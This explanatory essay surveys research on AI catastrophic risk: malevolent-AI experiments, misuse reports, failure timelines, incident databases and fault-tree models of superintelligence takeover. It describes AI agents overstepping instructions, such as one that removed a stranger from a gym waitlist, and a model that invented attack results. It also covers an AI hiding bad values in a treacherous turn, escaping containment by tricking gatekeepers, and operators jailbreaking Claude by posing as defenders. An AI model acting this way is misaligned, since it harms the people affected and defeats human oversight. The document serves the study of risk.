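Civilisation would almost certainly collapse without anyone intending it. The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. With a 0.01% chance per person, the risk falls to about 5% per decade. Whether error is worse than terror then depends on whether slips are more common than a wish to end the world among people with access. Torres had some evidence about slips, including a US government laboratory's contamination of a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. Nobody has comparable evidence about how many people would press the button on purpose.

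The two categories can also overlap. A cult preparing for the end of the world might release a pathogen earlier than it meant to, or a state seeking dominance might misjudge how many nuclear weapons it could use without causing a nuclear winter. Both intend harm, but the cult didn't intend to cause the disaster then, and the state didn't intend extinction. Several of the eleven builders are in the state's position. For example, an army might deliberately build a malevolent AI to win a war, then lose control of it and cause a catastrophe it didn't intend. Under the 2019 split, this case would be both misuse and an accident.

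### Three robots that differ by one line

Someone who wants a harmful AI may not need to build it from scratch. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much they had to change a helpful robot to make it harmful. They imagined a person playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, while a robot assistant with X-ray vision points out the right cup.

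In their laboratory version, two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, moved around an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One stood in for the person and the other was the assistant. The floor had two response buttons, one correct and one incorrect. Only the assistant had information about which was correct, and the stand-in headed for one of them without it.

About once a second, the assistant predicted which button the stand-in was approaching. It then considered five actions: doing nothing, going to the left or right button, or pointing at the left or right button. For each action it simulated where both robots would end up, and it gave each of them a score that was higher the further that robot finished from the incorrect button. Finally, it combined the scores into a single value q and chose the action with the highest q, provided that the options differed enough to matter. The three experiments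 differed only in the line of code that calculated q:

- **Ethical:** q = the stand-in's score
- **Competitive:** q = the assistant's own score
- **Aggressive:** q = minus the stand-in's score

The ethical robot waved and pointed to the correct button when the stand-in was going the wrong way, and otherwise did not intervene. The competitive robot went to the correct button itself, whatever the stand-in was doing. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button when the stand-in was about to choose correctly, and did nothing when the stand-in was already making a mistake. It never went to the correct button itself, so it gained nothing from the harm it caused.

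The experiment shows that at least one working design can go from helping to harming without gaining new abilities. The assistant's knowledge of the game and its predictions about the stand-in stayed the same, and only the value it placed on the outcome changed. This is a physical version of Yampolskiy's example of a hacker who reverses the sign of a fitness function.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how easily people could corrupt other machines. Vanderelst and Winfield had full access to a program they had written, so they measured the size of the change, not how hard it would be to break in and make it. Their program also had its goal in a single readable line, and Loosemore's designs with many weak constraints would have no such line to edit. The stand-in for the human player always followed the assistant's pointing, whereas a person who had lost money twice would probably stop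 taking its advice.

Vanderelst and Winfield nevertheless claimed that people can always exploit the AI needed for an ethical robot to make an unethical one. Their general argument was that a robot that helps people has to understand their preferences and weaknesses, and the same understanding would help it hurt them. That seems right, though it doesn't show how much work the conversion would take.

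They also considered a technical defence in which a robot checks its ethical rules against a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that prevention needs legislation as well as engineering. Winfield and Yampolskiy later co-wrote *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) with philosophers and other engineers. This position paper described intentional misuse of AI as an often overlooked possibility.

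### Does publishing help attackers?

One objection to this research is that attackers can read it too. Pistono and Yampolskiy replied that they had withheld any detail that was useful to attackers, not obvious and not quickly fixable. This rule still let them publish details that could help attackers, if those details were obvious or defenders could fix them quickly. They also asked other researchers to publish concrete solutions before releasing any dangerous source code.

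This reply relies on an analogy with computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads to a repair, and the flaw is of little use to an attacker once users have installed it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accepted that disclosing software vulnerabilities often favours defenders but argued that nobody can assume the same about AI research. Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would discover the knowledge anyway. They thought AI researchers had adopted conclusions from computer security too readily and should look at a broader set of fields.

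By these standards, the 2016 papers probably did little harm. A doomsday cult learns nothing from being listed as a possible builder of malevolent AI, and any programmer could think of putting a minus sign in front of a score. But the benefits of the papers don't fit the security model well either. A software update can't supply a missing oversight board, and Vanderelst and Winfield said that engineering alone couldn't solve the problem they had demonstrated. The benefit of publishing had to come from persuading people to make laws, which takes much longer than fixing a program. A paper that gave a working method for an attack that had no defence would be much harder to justify.

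### From builders to rulers

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) were concerned more with who holds power when advanced AI arrives than with who builds a dangerous system. They defined malevolent people as those with very high levels of the "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without regard for morality), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (taking pleasure in causing pain). Everyone has these traits to some degree, but they were worried about the extreme end, where they placed Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

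Such people often seek power, and some of their traits may help them get it. If they ran an AI project, they might take more risks and ignore warning signs, which would make an accident more likely. They might also make threats more readily, causing conflicts to escalate. In the worst case, a dictator obtains a perfectly obedient AI and the technology to become immortal, and rules permanently. This could happen even if the AI had no flaw and was not designed to be malevolent.

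Althaus and Baumann's main proposal was to develop tests of malevolence that people can't cheat, and to use them to select heads of government, chief executives and the people whose feedback trains advanced AI. Questionnaires don't work well, because a clever and malevolent candidate will lie. Former colleagues may know more, although the candidate could have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fool but would require considerable scientific progress. Althaus and Baumann compared such screening to the intrusive checks for a top-secret security clearance, which most people would find unacceptable for a routine job.

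They acknowledged that tests would make errors and that a government could use them to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Even a good test could make serious errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of candidates are dangerously malevolent, and that a test identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the candidates it flags would be dangerously malevolent.

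The historical evidence is also uncertain. Political instability and extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than the leaders' personalities, and historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann considered the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risk factors, such as war and the loss of trust in institutions, fairly weak and were only somewhat confident in the connection. In its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates the problem as "sometimes recommended" and finds fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities.

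Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, dropped the requirement of malice. He counted any catastrophe as misuse if human decisions were its main cause, so the category includes wars that no leader wanted. He considered war the biggest threat in the category, but he based his scores on intuition rather than rigorous evidence.

### Malicious use in 2025 and 2026

Pistono and Yampolskiy predicted that people would produce unfriendly AI as deliberately as they already produced computer viruses. They also repeated Yampolskiy's expectation that buyers would add their own goals to off-the-shelf AI, this time applying it to superintelligence. The documented cases of malicious use in 2025 and 2026 look more like the second prediction, because they mostly involved general-purpose models that companies built for ordinary customers, although the models were not superintelligent.

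Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The operators got the model to cooperate by falsely claiming to be doing defensive security work. This case falls under deliberate harm after deployment in Yampolskiy's table.

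The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic later banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers selected operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from fraud and surveillance to conventional weapons. The actors included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. The 2016 list included governments, corporations and criminals, as well as doomsday cults and people seeking suicide by AI, but the company's summary of the actors doesn't mention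 the last two groups. According to the news site CyberScoop, the report showed that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

These reports can't show how common purpose-built malevolent AI is. Anthropic sees only how people use its own models, so a group that trained a malicious system in secret would not appear in its data. The company also chose which cases to publish and made the estimates itself. The reports do show that a malicious group can do serious damage without building its own AI.

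That affects which remedies are likely to work. An oversight board that reviewed research proposals, as Yampolskiy wanted, would have seen a plan for a commercial assistant, not for espionage. In the 2025 case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. It could do this because customers reached the model through its service. Pistono and Yampolskiy had argued that proprietary software helps malevolent builders, but here the company's control over its software helped it stop malicious users. If the group had run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, no provider could have cut off its access by banning accounts.

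## Timelines of AI failures (2016–2018)

While writing about malevolent AI, Yampolskiy also collected cases in which AI systems had failed without anyone intending harm. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) listed 16 such failures from 1959 to 2016 and used them to predict how more capable systems would fail. The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of the Microsoft Corporation, appears to be a joke. *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) repeated the prediction and described its collection as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. Unlike a table of possible causes, a list of dated events could in principle show whether failures are becoming more common.

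### Sixteen failures

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker listed only failures of the intelligence a system was supposed to have, which ruled out ordinary software bugs. They excluded hacking and other deliberate harm, and listed only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, although many kinds kept recurring. Some examples came from Yampolskiy's Facebook and Twitter contacts.

The earliest entry in the timeline is the General Problem Solver of 1959, a program that could solve formal puzzles but not real-world problems. In 1982, Eurisko, a program designed to make discoveries, found a way to cheat when one of its rules learned to take credit for what other rules had discovered. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. The timeline attributes the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices, to complex trading software and describes it as a trillion-dollar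 loss.

Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016. They include a fatal self-driving car accident, a Microsoft chatbot called Tay that became abusive on Twitter, and a game lost by AlphaGo, a Go program of world-champion strength, in a match it won 4–1. The lost game and the fatal accident each have one entry.

The rules didn't settle every case. The timeline excludes deaths caused by early industrial robots because the robots' intelligence wasn't to blame, yet it includes a robot that grabbed and killed a man at a car plant in 2015. The flash crash is also a doubtful case because the software involved may have worked as intended, as may the trading programs that have no clear place in Yampolskiy's table.

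The authors also divided failures by whether they occur in the learning phase or the performance phase. In the learning phase, a system may learn something other than what its designers wanted. One program learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles around its target because it was rewarded for only part of the right behaviour. In the performance phase, a system may fail for any of the causes in Yampolskiy's table. But they arranged the timeline by year rather than by phase.

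### From narrow AI to superintelligence

The prediction that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker drew from the list has four steps:

1. An AI system designed to do X will eventually fail to do X.
2. As AI systems become more capable, their failures become more frequent and more serious.
3. AGI can do everything that narrow systems do, so it can fail in all the ways they fail, as well as in new ways when those failures combine.
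4. A single failure of a superintelligence may cause a catastrophe from which nobody can recover.

If all four hold, the safety measures around a superintelligence must never fail, but eventually they will. The paper acknowledges this and says that no permanent, 100% safe option is foreseeable. It also describes a ban on AGI as unlikely to succeed, but says that narrow AI could provide most of AGI's benefits.

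The claim that every system eventually fails is close to true by definition. Even a small chance of failure becomes a near certainty if it stays the same and recurs often enough. But the wait may be short or extremely long. A system with a 10% yearly chance of failure lasts ten years on average, and one with a one-in-a-million chance lasts a million years. Failure also isn't certain if engineers improve the system quickly enough. If the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that the system ever fails is only about 19%. The advice to "just wait longer" if a security system hasn't failed means that no observation could prove the claim wrong.

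Failing to do X is also different from the danger that writers on superintelligence feared most. When Bostrom's machine turns the solar system into a calculating device, it succeeds at the task it was given. The closest entry is Eurisko, which did well by its own measure in a way its designer hadn't wanted. Most of the paper's predictions for narrow AI are much milder, such as joke-writing software that sometimes isn't funny.

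The timeline should be most useful for showing that failures are becoming more frequent. It was presented as showing an exponential trend, and Yampolskiy repeated that claim about a longer version in *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), an article for the website Mind Matters.

| Period | Entries in the 2016 list | Entries in the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1979 | 1 | 2 |
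| 1980–1989 | 2 | 2 |
| 1990–2009 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 3 | 3 |
| 2015–2016 | 10 | 13 |
| **Total** | **16** | **20** |

Neither list fits an exponential curve well, since both are empty from 1984 to 2009. Spam filters, satellite navigation and machine translation all came into wide use during those years, and the authors themselves mentioned that all three regularly make mistakes. The 2020 list also stops in 2016, so its four additional entries are older failures that Yampolskiy later found or decided to include. Three of them date from 2015 and 2016, which makes the recent rise steeper even though the list adds no failures from after 2016.

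Listing only first occurrences makes the problem worse, because if a thousand cars crashed in the same way, the timeline would show one crash. The timeline measures how often people notice a new kind of failure, which may be only weakly related to how often AI systems fail.

Even a complete list would need a denominator, meaning some measure of how much people use AI. The number of failures on a list is the product of four factors:

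listed failures = amount of use × failures per use × share reported × share included

The list gets longer when people use more AI systems, when journalists pay more attention to them, or when more kinds of failure are included. Both use and press attention were far greater by 2016 than in 1983, and the authors conceded that the list "could be grown almost infinitely" depending on what they included. The timeline doesn't show that failures are becoming more serious either, since arguably its most dangerous event is the false nuclear alarm of 1983 and one of its latest is a program's loss in a board game.

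The step from narrow AI to AGI depends on a general system containing every narrow one, along with its failures. A general system can fail in any domain where people use it, but some systems fail because they are narrow. In 2011, when a user told a voice assistant to "call me an ambulance", it began to address the user as Ambulance. A system that understood more about the world would be less likely to make that mistake. Combining abilities could still cause new failures, as the authors said, but a list of failures by narrow systems contains no examples of them.

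No list of past failures can support the last step, because people can compile such a list only if humanity survived every failure on it. For the same reason, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none will come. If the yearly risk were constant, ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 26% a year.

The case for an unrecoverable failure therefore has to rest on other arguments, mainly that a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also assumed that a superintelligence is either safe and controlled or it isn't. That assumption fits a hard takeoff, but in a soft one people might notice partial failures in time to correct them.

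### The comparison with cybersecurity

The authors compared AI safety with cybersecurity to explain what made superintelligence different. When a security system fails, somebody usually loses money or privacy, or occasionally their life, and the defenders get another chance. Often the failure is only partial, such as a small data leak, so cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks. The authors thought failures of narrow AI were about equally serious, but that safety for a superintelligence had to prevent every successful attack. Developers also couldn't release an almost finished superintelligence to advanced users and wait for bug reports, because there might be only one test.

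This comparison strengthens the claim that systems eventually fail. An attacker searches for the rare conditions under which a system breaks, so a flaw that might never cause an accident can still be dangerous. A superintelligence working against its own restraints would be this kind of attacker. But the timeline's selection rule excluded hacking and every other deliberate cause, so under that rule its entries are evidence about systems that failed when nobody was trying to break them.

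The comparison doesn't supply a denominator. It illustrates the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable failures but gives no evidence for the unrecoverable kind. It also raises doubts about the list's purpose. The authors introduced their timeline by warning that people who cannot learn from history are doomed to repeat it, but later wrote that learning from failure is not an option with AGI. If they were right, a record of past failures can make narrow AI safer but can do much less about the danger that concerned them most.

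They reached a similar conclusion by comparing an AGI with a person. They thought the best anyone could hope for was to reduce unsafe behaviour to a level society can survive, since laws, education and religion have never made people completely safe. Cybersecurity has the same goal, which would be acceptable for AGI if one AGI's failure did limited damage. The dispute therefore again depends on whether a single system could become powerful enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

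### Incident databases

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes several projects that have documented AI incidents since 2018. One of the most prominent is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profit organisations. He modelled it on incident reporting in aviation, which has helped make flying safer. Another project, the AIAAIC Repository, also covers controversies over matters such as job losses and misleading marketing. It listed 1,009 incidents and 411 issues by September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

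The AI Incident Database accepts cases of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor, which uses language models to sort groups of news articles into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident, and unrelated events. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents.

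Recorded AI incidents are rising quickly. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures from Stanford's annual AI Index cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. By September 2026, the numbering on the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697.

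Outside organisations also contribute schemes for coding these incidents. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that records how harm was distributed and in which sector it occurred. Another records the system's goal, its technology and the technical failure, and a third comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Researchers can use these codes to count one type of incident over several years without counting a lost game of Go together with a death.

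The 2016 timeline excluded intentional harm, a rule that would omit about half of the incidents that databases recorded for 2025. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* describes an analysis of 346 incidents from that year, a slightly smaller total than Stanford's. Of these, 179 involved voices, videos or images that impersonated someone, and such impersonation is usually deliberate.

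A database can still give a misleading picture of a trend. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added an entry about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife, but the news article about his arrest dates from October 2022. Anyone who counted entries by date added would count this as a new incident. The OECD's monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it may treat later coverage of the same event as a new one. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

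Human editors avoid some of these duplicates, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that editors and submitters may classify similar cases differently, and recommends regular audits. Every database also depends on somebody noticing the harm, recognising that AI was involved and telling a journalist or editor. Databases will therefore probably include a fatal self-driving car crash in the United States but miss a credit-scoring program that quietly disadvantages certain neighbourhoods in a country with little English-language news coverage.

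### Comparing incidents with use

Mengesha and colleagues tried to account for how much AI was used, which the timeline had not done. They estimated harm and use in two successive years, then checked which had grown faster. For self-driving cars in the United States, they used crash reports that companies must file with a federal regulator and estimates of how far the cars had driven.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
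|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Reports per million miles | about 9.4 | about 5.4 |

Crash reports nearly doubled, but the cars drove more than three times as far, so reports per mile fell by over 40%. The estimate for 2025 is rough because it relies partly on milestones announced by the operator, Waymo. Allowing for such uncertainties, the estimated probability that use grew while harm per mile fell is 91%.

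They found a similar pattern in conversations where Americans asked chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from about 60% to about a third. This result is less certain because it relies on applying OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot.

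In both cases, the total number of failures rose, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had predicted. But they had also predicted that failures would increase in proportion to capability, and newer systems failed less often per use. The totals rose because use grew faster than the failure rate fell. Two cases are too few to draw conclusions about AI in general, and neither measures whether the worst failures are becoming more severe.

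Other researchers have tried different denominators. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven in California for self-driving cars and, for deepfakes, the number of people who have bookmarked the main open-source tools. It also corrects for late reports and uses Google search data to separate public attention from actual risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI use is growing faster than an index of incidents. But it warns that journalists may lose interest in incidents as AI becomes routine, so part of the apparent improvement could come from missing reports.

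Incident data are least helpful for malicious acts, which Yampolskiy considered the most dangerous. Attackers don't announce how often they try, and people rarely report failed attacks. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't say whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were becoming more harmful. One of their sources recorded 117 data breaches at large firms in one year and 50 in a later one, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall mostly to noise and to changes in who contributed data.

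The Loss of Control Observatory collects cases closer to the scenarios in the older schemes, such as AI systems deceiving users or ignoring their instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* includes a case in which a gym member's AI agent in Australia removed another person from a waiting list to get its user into a morning class. The agent later apologised but couldn't restore the other person's place.

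The incidents were reported in posts on the social network X, mainly by software developers, and most caused no serious harm. The jump in July could mean that AI agents misbehaved more often, that more developers were using them, or that more people were posting about the problem, perhaps because of that month's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The number of posts alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The Observatory's researchers want governments to make AI companies monitor and report serious incidents. The companies could also publish their usage figures, so that the number of incidents could be compared with how much people use the models. But the reporting laws in force in the European Union and California don't require even the incident reports to be public.

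## Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence catastrophe (2016–2017)

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for the case in which a superintelligence takes control from humanity. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a disaster into smaller events whose probabilities are easier to estimate. Engineers use fault trees for rare disasters such as reactor meltdowns, whose probability they can't estimate by counting past cases. A superintelligence catastrophe poses the same problem. Yampolskiy's table had listed separate ways for a system to become dangerous, while a fault tree also shows which events have to happen together.

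### How a fault tree works

The top event in a fault tree is the disaster. The events that could cause it go below it, then the causes of those events, and so on down to basic events, which the analyst doesn't break down further. Gates connect each event to its causes. An AND gate means the event happens only if all the causes below it happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose a cellar floods if water gets in AND the pump fails, and water gets in if a pipe bursts OR the river rises. The basic events are the burst pipe, the rising river and the pump failure. Two combinations are just sufficient for a flood: a burst pipe with a failed pump, and a rising river with a failed pump. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. Pump failure is in both, so a more reliable pump makes both combinations less likely, while better pipes make only the first less likely. The pump is a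 safety measure, and its failure is an event in the tree.

Fault trees date from 1961, when engineers used them to look for faults in a missile launch control system, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025). A 1975 US study of reactor safety was the first to use them on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

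### Six conditions for a catastrophe

The top event in Barrett and Baum's tree is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by a superintelligence. Below it, an AND gate joins two branches: the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each branch requires three conditions.

For the superintelligence to gain the advantage:

1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
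2. Someone builds a seed AI, which can start recursive self-improvement.
3. Containment fails.

For its actions to be unsafe:

4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

This makes the catastrophe conjunctive, meaning that all six events must occur, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Other writers disputed this structure. The tree includes failures of containment, goal safety and deterrence, like the failure of the pump. Barrett and Baum assumed in the model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so people who lived comfortably under a benevolent machine ruler would not count as victims.

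The second condition has an OR gate, because designers could build a seed AI by inventing a new kind of mind, emulating a whole human brain or using some other method. A new kind of mind could be an AGI or a system that is good at little besides AI research. It could also be a partial imitation of the brain or something else. Whole brain emulation has an AND gate, because researchers must scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model.

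Containment covers anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, including limits on takeoff and restraints on a finished superintelligence. Barrett and Baum described this gate inconsistently. They wrote that containment fails if takeoff limits *or* superintelligence containment fails, but then explained that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains the result. The second version fits their definition better, since a working restraint at either stage would be enough to prevent the advantage.

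Limits on takeoff fail if the limits on either hard or soft takeoff fail. Both kinds of takeoff can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Containment of a finished superintelligence fails if its developers never try to contain it or if it escapes, for example by tricking a gatekeeper or pretending to malfunction.

The fourth condition is the most detailed. Barrett and Baum distinguished attempts that require a mathematical proof of safety before launch, attempts to train the AI towards good goals during takeoff, and all other attempts. Each can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 basic events. Under the 2019 split, an adversary's interference would be misuse and a coding error would be an accident,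 so one branch of the tree contains both.

Barrett and Baum also drew a second version of this part using specific safety measures. Designers could give a seed AI safe goals, make its goals stable, keep it open to training during takeoff or take some other precaution. Barrett and Baum didn't know whether one of these would be enough or all four were necessary, so they labelled the gate joining them "AND/OR?". They used the same label for the gate above it, which combines measures built in before takeoff with measures taken during takeoff.

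Finally, they added five interventions: review boards, safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AIs, and enforcement by other AIs. Each intervention changes the probabilities of particular events by different amounts. A review board might often stop a large project to imitate the brain but have little influence over an AI that emerges from the internet. Enhanced humans might keep up with a soft takeoff, but a hard one would be too fast for them.

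### Calculating the probability of the top event

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they considered many of the values highly uncertain and thought that rigorous estimates would need much more research. But anyone who has estimates for the basic events can calculate upwards through the gates. If the events below a gate are independent, the formulas are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

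The second formula works by finding the chance that none of the events happens and subtracting it from one. If the events may be dependent, their separate probabilities give only a range for an OR gate:

largest pᵢ ≤ P ≤ the smaller of 1 and (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

For an OR gate, P is lowest when the less likely events happen only alongside the most likely one, and highest when the events overlap as little as possible. For an AND gate, P can't exceed the smallest pᵢ, and it may be as low as zero if the events tend to exclude each other.

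Here is a small tree based on part of theirs, with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds a seed AI of a new design and a 10% chance that someone builds one by emulating a brain. Containment has a 50% chance of failing and goal safety a 40% chance. If all four events are independent and the remaining conditions are certain to hold, then

P(seed AI) = 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

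P(catastrophe) = 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

Suppose a review board halves the chance that someone builds a seed AI of a new design, or that better confinement halves the chance that containment fails.

| Intervention | Changed input | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.6% |
| Review board | New design: 20% to 10% | 3.8% |
| Better confinement | Containment failure: 50% to 25% | 2.8% |

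Confinement halves the total because, like the pump, it is in every minimal cut set. The review board reduces the total by only about a third because somebody could still emulate a brain. The better choice also depends on what each intervention would cost.

The choice of gate can matter more than the inputs. Suppose each of the four measures for a seed AI has an independent 50% chance of failing. If any one working measure is enough to keep the AI safe, all four must fail before it is unsafe, which has a probability of about 6%. If all four are necessary, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, and the probability is about 94%. Barrett and Baum suggested handling uncertainty about which gate is correct by assigning a probability to each version.

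### The disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) published the first numbers for the tree in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used the six conditions to compare the views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had criticised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They found three disagreements that affected the risk and matched each to a condition in the tree.

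The first is whether people can detect an AI's bad values in time. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires an AI of middling intelligence to hide those values. Goertzel thought such an AI would find a web of lies too complicated to maintain. He thought it would probably misbehave before it learned either that people disapproved or how to hide its behavior. Baum and colleagues called this the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, people would get an early warning and containment would be more likely to succeed.

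The second is how hard it is to give an AI desirable values. Bostrom thought it would be much easier to build an AI whose goal was to count grains of sand than one with human values. Goertzel accepted that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but thought that AI systems, which were getting better at learning complicated things, might manage it.

The third is whether an AI with bad values would improve them on its own. Bostrom argued that an AI would protect its current goals, because its future self would be more likely to achieve them if it still had them. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on universal values such as joy, growth and choice, although he admitted these might be abstract enough to permit things people would find abhorrent.

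Baum and colleagues translated these positions into probabilities of failure and decided how much weight each position deserved. The probabilities come from their own reading of the arguments, not from estimates that Bostrom or Goertzel had given.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
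| Humans fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

They set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience. Multiplying the values in each column gives a 51% chance of catastrophe for Bostrom's positions and 10% for Goertzel's. The paper's own weights give about 25%, and equal weights give about 26%.

The two experts' results differ by a factor of about five. In the table, Bostrom's number is 1.2 times Goertzel's for containment, 2.25 times for human attempts at goal safety and 1.9 times for the AI's own goals. On these inputs, the experts disagree most about whether people can give an AI good values. Containment contributes least to the difference because Baum and colleagues reasoned that detecting bad values is only one part of containing an AI, so they set the two experts' numbers only 0.1 apart.

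That small gap also limits the effect of a judgement that may become outdated. Barrett and Baum gave the treacherous turn little weight partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. Reversing the weights for containment, so that Bostrom's position got 0.9, would raise the combined estimate only from 25% to 29%.

The analysis also showed that one intervention can affect two conditions in opposite directions. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes it easier to contain, but may keep it from learning human values. Suppose strict confinement lowers the chance of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the chance that goal safety fails from 0.4 to 0.5. The product is 0.2 either way, so confinement would not change the combined risk. Bostrom had proposed physically isolating the scientists on a single international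 project, while Goertzel favoured an open project with plenty of contact between the AI and people. Baum and colleagues did not estimate which effect is larger.

### How far to trust the numbers

Baum and colleagues offered the numbers mainly as an illustration and thought readers could learn more from the details of the analysis than from the results. They warned that individual inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that both experts could be mistaken. They also thought 25% was probably too high because it isn't certain that anyone will build a seed AI. If the chance of someone building one were 10%, the estimate would fall to 2.5%. Jackson and colleagues point out that better estimates would still be hard to check because there are no past catastrophes to compare them with.

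Multiplying the inputs also assumes they are independent. Suppose half of AI projects are careless and half are careful. Containment and goal safety each have a 90% chance of failing in a careless project and a 10% chance in a careful one. Across all projects, each measure fails half the time, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance that both fail. The true figure is 41%, because the two failures tend to happen together in careless projects.

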